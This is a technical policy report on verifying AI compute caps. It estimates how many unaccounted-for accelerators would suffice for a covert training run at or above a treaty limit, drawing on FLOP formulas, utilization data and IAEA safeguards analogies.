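# How many hidden AI chips would suffice for a training run at or above a treaty's compute cap

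## Compute caps, chip inventories and the question of how many missing chips matter

A compute cap is a limit, agreed between states, on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. International caps exist so far only as proposals. They could be practical to enforce mainly because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can watch a computation. The parties would inventory AI chips and check that those chips do only permitted work.

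No inventory on that scale will be complete, so inspectors have to know whether the missing chips would together be enough for a training run above the cap. To judge that, they need to find the smallest number of chips that would be enough, which is plainly somewhere between ten and ten million.

### Units of training

Developers build a large AI model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining. In this stage, the model makes predictions about a very large body of data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) after each batch to improve the predictions. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, shape how the model behaves.

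Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Its speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second ("16-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and "dense" means the chip skips none of them). At that speed, one H100 would take about a billion seconds, or three decades, to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Developers shorten the run by spreading it over many chips at once.

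Inventories mix old chips with new ones, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the amount of chip capacity with the same peak speed as one H100, so a chip with twice that peak speed counts as two.

A chip-year is the work one accelerator does in one year. A thousand chips working for six months supply 500 chip-years, as do 500 chips working for a year or 6,000 working for a month. A hidden group of 6,000 chips is easier to find than one of 500, but inspectors have only a month to find it before the work is finished, instead of a year.

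### What the present thresholds do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards the unchecked development of superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, while runs below 10^22 FLOP would require neither.

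A separate hardware rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule covers clusters much smaller than a data center. By implication, though, groups of 16 or fewer may lawfully remain unmonitored, so inspectors would not see some capacity even if everyone complied.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by the standards of current AI. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Negotiators could change the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

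Two laws already in force also contain compute thresholds, but neither limits how much anyone may train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a figure still in the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), its developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and misuse.

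The EU's rules for general-purpose models, including these duties, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated this October. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether the compute threshold will last. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold.

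California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, provides a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

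*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) listed SB 53 among the state's current AI statutes on 17 November 2026. Newsom proposed additional rules a day later. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), his plan would add emergency shutdown authority, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. The summary does not express this cap in FLOP.

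A developer that passes the 10^25 FLOP reporting threshold in Europe may continue training and has good reason to file the paperwork. But a developer that exceeds a compute cap has no lawful way to declare the run, so inspectors verifying the cap have to look for unreported training.

### Why count chips, and what the count can show

Taking a chip leaves a gap where it was, unlike copying training data, code or a finished model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on large-scale training, describes a typical large run as using hundreds or thousands of specialized accelerators, linked by fast connections, for weeks or months. Such runs leave a large physical and logistical footprint, and generally only sizable organizations attempt them.

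The chips are also expensive, and only a few companies make them. Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration to track new production, since officials can record each accelerator near its source and follow it from there. Existing chips are harder to track. To find them, Scher and colleagues would use supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration as insufficient because the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back.

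Shavit points out that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, since running a model needs much less communication between chips than training it does. The practical time to intervene is therefore before or during the training run, while it still depends on many working accelerators.

An inventory estimates the number of missing chips by subtracting those accounted for from those sold. In an invented example, manufacturers' records show sales of a million chips. Inspectors have located 990,000 and have proof that another 4,000 are scrap, which leaves 6,000 unaccounted for. Some of these may have gone to a recycler without paperwork, some may be clerical errors in the sales records, and some may be running in an undeclared facility. Inspectors can't tell from the subtraction how many, if any, are in such a facility. The subtraction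 would also miss any chip that never entered the sales records.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a list of chips what the chips are being used for. The same hardware can run permitted or forbidden training, and the two look alike from outside the building. Shavit therefore proposes two measures in addition to chip accounting. Firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and developers would keep records detailed enough for inspectors to confirm which training run had produced each snapshot. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips to determine with high probability whether the owner had broken the rules in the past few months.

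But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. If an owner understates the total, inspectors can't sample the undeclared chips, however good the firmware is. Shavit accepts that this limits the whole scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Because of these chips, and because developers might train less efficiently on ordinary hardware, the system can reliably detect only runs above a certain size. To defend a cap, a verifier has to show that this minimum size is below the cap.

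The floor depends on a number of chips, not a percentage. Scher and colleagues make this point in response to the view that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock and make old, untracked chips irrelevant. In the invented example, inspectors have accounted for 99.4 percent of the total, leaving 6,000 accelerators. Whether that is good enough depends on what those 6,000 could train. If the world's stock were ten times larger, the same percentage would leave 60,000.

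### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors settled on an answer to a similar question, how much missing nuclear material matters, in the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 percent of that isotope. Both figures allow for material lost in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

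The IAEA pairs the quantity with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal weapon components, assuming the facilities exist and the state has already tested the processes. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take seven to ten days. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

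These conversion times help determine how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA set its timeliness goals at one month for unirradiated material that can be used directly in a weapon, three months for directly usable material in irradiated form, such as the plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or transmutation. The goals could be longer in a state where inspectors had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The same edition classed any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly. An accounting tolerance in a chip agreement would serve the same purpose by setting how many chips can be unaccounted for before the parties treat the gap as a possible violation.

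These figures depend a good deal on judgment. An expert advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Cochran thinks the quantities for directly usable material should be about one-eighth as large, and cites an estimate that a technically advanced state could build a 20-kiloton weapon with 3 kilograms of plutonium. The timeliness goals have similar problems, since a month is longer than the seven to ten days a state would need to work metal into components, but still too short for diplomacy to stop it.

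*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a significant quantity is not, as commonly believed, the minimum amount of nuclear material a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the cost makes any change politically charged. Whoever sets a figure for chips should expect the same pressure. A lower figure is safer but costs more to verify, and the choice depends heavily on how skilled the violator is assumed to be.

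For AI, the equivalent of the significant quantity is a number of chips, and the equivalent of the conversion time is the time those chips need to complete a forbidden run. A state cannot reduce the plutonium it needs for a bomb by waiting longer, but it can do the same training with half as many chips in twice the time. The number of missing chips that is tolerable therefore depends on the length of the run, which can continue only until other parties discover it.

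Chip inspectors have an easier task than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because chips can be counted. The IAEA distinguishes material in item form, meaning individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies, from material in bulk form, such as liquids, gases and powders. Inspectors can count items, but they have to measure bulk material, which introduces errors. Cochran puts the unexplained difference at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, processes some 800 kilograms of plutonium, so its books can be off by 4 to 8 kilograms a year even if nobody has taken anything. That is between half and one significant quantity, and some commercial plants are ten times larger.

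Accelerators such as the H100 are counted individually rather than measured by weight, so a chip inventory has no measurement error that grows with the number of chips handled. Its gaps come from poor records and from places where nobody has looked, and more work can in principle close both.

### The inputs, in order

The estimate of how many chips would suffice needs four inputs:

1. **Target.** The amount of training compute, in FLOP, that the covert run would have to reach. The cap is the natural starting point, though not the only candidate.
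2. **Chip output.** The useful training arithmetic that one H100-equivalent completes in a year, which is less than its peak speed implies because no run keeps its chips fully busy. Dividing the target by this output gives the run's size in chip-years.
3. **Run length.** The time for which the run could continue before other parties discovered it. Dividing the chip-years by this time, in years, gives a number of chips: 500 chip-years in half a year takes 1,000.
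4. **Lost efficiency.** The factor by which a covert run needs more chip-years than an ordinary run that yields an equally good model. If the factor is two, the 1,000 chips become 2,000.

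## Choosing the amount of training compute the estimate must cover

The obvious choice is a covert run that just reaches the cap, but a verifier may have reasons to look for a larger run, and the agreement's counting rules can raise or lower the amount of compute the estimate must cover. To compare these options, the verifier first needs a way to calculate how much compute a run used.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

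Few developers publish the total FLOP of a run. Anyone who knows the size of the model and of its training data can estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the model's number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and text processed twice counts twice.

The 6 is the number of operations the chips do for each parameter and each token. To make a prediction, they multiply an incoming number by the parameter and add the result to a sum, which is two operations. They then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic and so adds four more.

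Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", networks that contain many alternative blocks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones a single token uses.

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, disclosed both figures. The company released the model in December 2024 and trained it further to make R1, the reasoning model it released a month later. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

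C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to stop training V3 after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure for V3.

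### The largest known runs

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that maintains a public database of more than 3,200 AI models, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 150 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The proposed and existing thresholds are all below this amount.

| Threshold | FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: monitoring begins | 10^22 | 1/50,000 |
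| Draft agreement: ban on new training runs | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 1/50 |
| California SB 53: frontier model | 10^26 | 1/5 |

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and larger runs may have taken place since. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued, the largest run would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. Leading developers have the hardware for larger runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five of them were each using between roughly 600,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

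The leading American laboratories now seldom publish N or D, so outsiders have to estimate training compute in other ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and an assumed utilization. Another, described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is to fit a curve of test score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then use the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. This works best among models of similar algorithmic efficiency, because a laboratory with better methods than its rivals will appear to have used more compute than it did.

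Epoch AI attaches a 90 percent confidence range to each estimate of training compute. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. For a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the range runs from about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

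Outside estimates of training compute may be too high. This week Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as a pseudonymous forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

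Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" means the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov had estimated the original training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure was working with about a quarter of that.

If Anthropic's figures are right, several of the most capable models fall below California's threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still be well below the compute used to train most of these models. A cap of 10^26 FLOP looks like a fifth of the frontier if Grok 4 is the measure, but it might not constrain some leading developers.

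### Crossing the line, matching it or exceeding it

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the estimate must cover a training run at the cap, 10^24 FLOP. The draft assumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a run slightly over the cap is as much a violation as one far over it. The cap is low because nobody knows how much training compute it takes for a run to become dangerous, and an inspector who accepts this reasoning has no basis for ignoring a run just over the cap.

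The parties may instead mainly fear falling behind one another. If everyone is allowed to train openly up to 10^24 FLOP, a state that secretly trains a model with that much compute only matches the largest lawful run, and it could have trained the same model openly on better-run hardware.

It might still gain in other ways. The draft allows training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, and a covert run would escape that restriction. Matching the size of lawful runs would also matter if the agreement reserved runs that large for a few supervised projects because the resulting models could, for example, help design a biological weapon. An unsupervised model would then be dangerous even if it were no larger than the lawful ones.

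A violator has to exceed the cap by some multiple to gain a lead in scale. Ten is a reasonable multiple to test, since it equals about 17 months of growth if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the target becomes 10^25, and the run needs ten times as many chip-years as a run at the cap. Negotiators who based the accounting tolerance on this target could therefore accept ten times as many missing chips, other things being equal, but smaller violations might go undetected.

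A training run just above the proposed cap would not give a violator a lead in scale over existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, each used four or five times the cap. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use only about twice as much compute as either of them, and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. Exceeding every existing model in scale would take more than 500 times the cap. However, the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found this improvement equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months.

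A verifier should therefore first calculate how many chips a run at the cap would need, then give the figure for ten times the cap beside it. The figure for the cap is the smallest number of chips with which a party could break the agreement. The tenfold figure helps the parties judge how much a violator could gain from a larger gap in the inventory.

### What counts towards the cap

There is no standard definition of training compute, so two inspectors who agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP can disagree about whether a model exceeds it. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new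 one once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters through a learning or search method. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which software adjusts the model's weights according to how well it does on tasks), and large searches over training settings if they update parameters. Producing synthetic data changes no parameters, so on a plain reading it does not count, however much compute it takes.

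When pretraining used nearly all of the compute, these differences hardly mattered. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* still describes later enhancements as far less compute-intensive than pretraining. That description fits DeepSeek-R1 less well. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, the model it was built on. The difference, roughly a fifth of the pretraining compute, is a loose estimate of the compute used in the later stages, since both figures are approximate. Six months after R1's release, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

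Much of the recent gain in capability has come from this later work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher.

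Kaplan was arguing against a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace themselves by limits on pretraining loss. If only pretraining is restricted, Kaplan expects laboratories to build smaller base models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Laboratories could get around a cap on pretraining compute in the same ways.

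Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining and another 6 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The model is lawful if a cap of 10^24 FLOP applies only to pretraining, but 20 percent over if the cap applies to all stages together. The chips do the same work in both cases, so a verifier who has to rule out such a model should base the estimate on the total compute across all stages.

The draft also prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap, and counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training. Many such models already have public weights, so a violator could start from one of them, skip pretraining and break the agreement with a run of just over 10^23 FLOP. Unless otherwise stated, the target from here on is a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but an inspector enforcing the whole draft would need a second estimate for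 this smaller run.

The number of chips needed also depends on the number format. Chips can often train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast. Under the draft, the FLOP count is either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. A run that uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout can therefore reach the cap in about half the chip time, which means an inspector has to worry about smaller groups of chips.

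### Project overhead

Before its final run, a laboratory tests ideas at small scale, abandons some attempts, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Project overhead is the compute used for this work and for later training stages, expressed as a multiple of the compute used in the final pretraining run. With an overhead of three, a project whose final pretraining run takes 10^24 FLOP needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

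The best public evidence on its size comes from company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. The last column below is calculated from the shares.

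| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D spending, as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

The shares are rough. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Their final-run figures also include post-training, which this report's definition counts as project overhead, so the multiples in the table are slightly low.

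Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not operations, and that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Measuring spending helps an inspector who is estimating chip-years, because a project must have its chips even while they sit idle between experiments. Spending on rented chips includes that idle time, since it depends on how long a company holds them.

It is debatable whether a covert project would need anything like this much. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, is quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* as regarding experiments as essential before a long and costly pretraining run, because a developer wants to be sure of the method before committing the compute. The article also gives the example of Grok 4, which evaluators did not find markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers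 suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had found. A covert team would have an extra reason to be careful, since a failed run would give other parties more time to discover the project.

Companies that follow the leaders can learn from publications, rumors and the leaders' own models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend proportionally less on experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and they draw no firm conclusion because they have data on only three companies. Elsewhere, Epoch AI argues more firmly that copying has not removed the need to experiment, since both followers still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

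But MiniMax and Z.ai were trying to improve on existing models and sell the results, so their accounts are weak evidence about a team that only wants to repeat someone else's run. With a published or stolen recipe, such a team would know the architecture, data mixture and settings, and could skip most of the search that produced them. It would still need some trial runs to get the software working on its own chips.

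How much overhead to assume therefore depends on the cap. At 10^24 FLOP, the training recipe is widely known. DeepSeek has published a detailed account of a run three times that size, and engineers at several companies have completed far larger ones. A team can also reach the cap with a mediocre model, so it can skip experiments that would only improve the model. If the cap is near the frontier, or the target is well above the cap, there may be no complete recipe to copy, and multiples of three to nine become more plausible.

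Inspectors want the smallest number of chips that could suffice, so the cautious choice at a cap of 10^24 is to assume almost no experimental overhead. The later training stages need no allowance if the cap already counts them. If the cap covers only pretraining, raising the compute target by a fifth would match DeepSeek-R1's later stages, and doubling it would match Grok 4's. An analyst who assumes that experiments use nine times the compute of the final run would conclude that a violator needs ten times as many chips, and would miss a competent team that simply followed instructions.

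## Converting training compute into chip-years

The run's size in chip-years is the compute target divided by one chip's yearly output, but a chip's specifications give only an upper limit on that output.

### The formula

Written out, the conversion is:

chip-years = training compute / (peak speed × utilization × 31.6 million seconds)

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, averaged over the whole run. Time when the chips stand idle counts against it. For one H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, the yearly output is

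(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 8,000 chip-years, and a run at the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP needs about 80. A competent team hopes for 40 percent utilization, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, advises engineers to aim for more. At 20 percent utilization, the run at the cap would need about 160 chip-years.

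The peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because manufacturers publish several for the same chip. NVIDIA's dense figures for the H100 are 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Data sheets often also quote a "sparse" figure that is twice as high. It applies only if half the weights are zero in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them, which is not the case in ordinary training.

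The same peak figure can therefore refer to different number formats, with or without sparsity. An H100's sparse 16-bit peak is also 1,979 trillion. For the older A100, *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) gives 156 trillion operations per second in the TF32 format, or 312 trillion with sparsity. The A100's dense 16-bit peak is also 312 trillion. Using the H100's sparse 16-bit figure in the formula would give 4,000 chip-years for a run of 10^26 FLOP instead of 8,000.

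Even the dense figure is unreachable in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites an engineering handbook in which the fastest achievable matrix multiplication on an H100 runs at 794.5 trillion operations per second, about 80 percent of the official peak. Training consists mostly of such multiplications, so 16-bit training on an H100 can reach at most roughly 80 percent of that peak.

### What keeps utilization down

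Chips that train one model together must exchange results at every step and often wait for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of one common kind of exchange at 10 to 15 percent on 64 chips. On a cluster of 512, assigning work to machines at random, rather than according to the network's layout, can make training two to three times slower. Splitting a run between distant sites adds further losses, which count toward the efficiency penalty.

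Chips also lose time reading from their own memory. A chip has to fetch each weight before using it, and this takes the same time whether the weight is then used for a thousand tokens or ten. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains why this slows mixtures of experts in particular. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so the chips fetch more weights for the same amount of arithmetic. They also have to send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts, and the experts that receive the most tokens delay the rest.

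*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports about a hundred small training runs on H100s. Models with 32 experts averaged 22.0 percent of the chips' peak speed, compared with 35.7 percent for models with one expert. In matched comparisons, the 32-expert models took 1.69 times as many chip-hours. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, so assuming 40 percent of peak speed may be too high for them.

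Stoppages also lower utilization. The chips work in lockstep, so one failure can halt all of them until the operator reloads the last saved copy of the model. Developers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which compares useful arithmetic with peak speed while the chips are training and often leaves out this lost time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore divides a run's FLOP by both MFU and "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on work that survives into the finished model. Utilization in the formula above is MFU times goodput, so a run with an MFU of 45 percent and a goodput of 90 percent has a utilization of about 40 percent.

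Goodput varies a lot. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports more than 90 percent effective training time for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The American company Reflection reached 77 percent this year on 6,144 chips.

Small runs stop less often because they have fewer chips to fail. A run of 80 chip-years could use 160 chips for six months. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours on some 16,000 chips, and at the same rate per chip, 160 chips would have one about every two weeks. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a less favorable Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, which scales to about two days for 160. If the run loses an hour at each restart, as Reflection found, it loses at most about 2 percent of its time. An inspector therefore can't count on breakdowns to slow a run near 10^24 FLOP by much.

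### Reported utilization

Recent reports of MFU range from under 20 percent to over 50 percent. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 percent in fairly small runs on H100s. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, with MFU falling slightly as the cluster grew. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model trained on A100s, reports an average of about 21 percent and 31 percent over the best stretch.

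The broadest survey, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), comes from Nvidia engineers and covers 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The average MFU was 25 percent. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35 percent and jobs on 768 averaged 17, so size alone did not explain the differences. Across large internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 percent that engineers consider healthy. If the company that designs the chips gets 20 to 25 percent in everyday research, a team of moderate skill may do no better.

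Some published MFU values are too high because the software miscounts operations. One job in the survey, on 288 chips, reported an MFU of 54 percent, which looked like one of the best in the fleet, but counters built into the chips showed about 26 percent. The training software had overestimated the size of the blocks of numbers that the model's experts worked on, and correcting this lowered the reported figure to 18 percent. Pedersen and colleagues found a second error of this kind in software for models that mix several types of layer. An inspector who relies on a developer's published MFU should check it against the chip-hours.

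### A check against three runs

That check needs only a run's training compute and its chip-hours, and a few developers have disclosed both. A year has 8,766 hours.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page with Meta's own figures, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That is about 3,500 chip-years. The 39.3 million hours that Notebookcheck gives is Meta's total for three models of different sizes, so using it would understate each chip's output by a fifth.

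DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or 304 chip-years. The report's often-quoted total of 2.788 million chip-hours includes later training but excludes experiments.

Beam, an open-weight model by Reflection, is the newest of the three. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company pretrained it on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, which comes to 368 chip-years. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the same as for DeepSeek-V3.

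| Run | Chip | FLOP | Chip-years used | FLOP per chip-year | Utilization (16-bit peak) | Chip-years predicted at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | H100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,500 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 35% | 3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 304 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 35% | 263 |
| Beam (2026) | GB300 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 368 | 0.9 × 10^22 | 13% | 118 |

At 40 percent, the formula underestimates the real figure for the two older runs by about 15 percent. For an inspector, an underestimate is the safer error. The two runs agree partly by luck, because DeepSeek's slower links and mixture-of-experts design happened to cancel out the gain from its faster 8-bit arithmetic.

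Beam needed three times as many chip-years as the formula predicts. Its chips have more than twice the peak speed of an H100, yet each completed less work in a year than an H100 did for Meta. Reflection explains much of the gap. The run's MFU was 21 percent when it ran smoothly and 18 percent on average, because the chips took about half an hour to return to 90 percent of normal speed after each of 103 recoveries. In 19 cases, another crash came before they had fully recovered. The cluster also spent 1.7 days on other work. Multiplying 18 percent by the goodput of 77 percent gives 14 percent, close to the 13 percent in the table.

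Much of that loss was avoidable. Reflection installed a batch of fixes for the last fifth of the run, and goodput rose to 92 percent. At that goodput and the steady MFU of 21 percent, the whole run would have needed about 240 chip-years instead of 368. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and Reflection's next run will presumably start with the fixes in place. A covert team might repeat such losses, but inspectors should not assume that it would.

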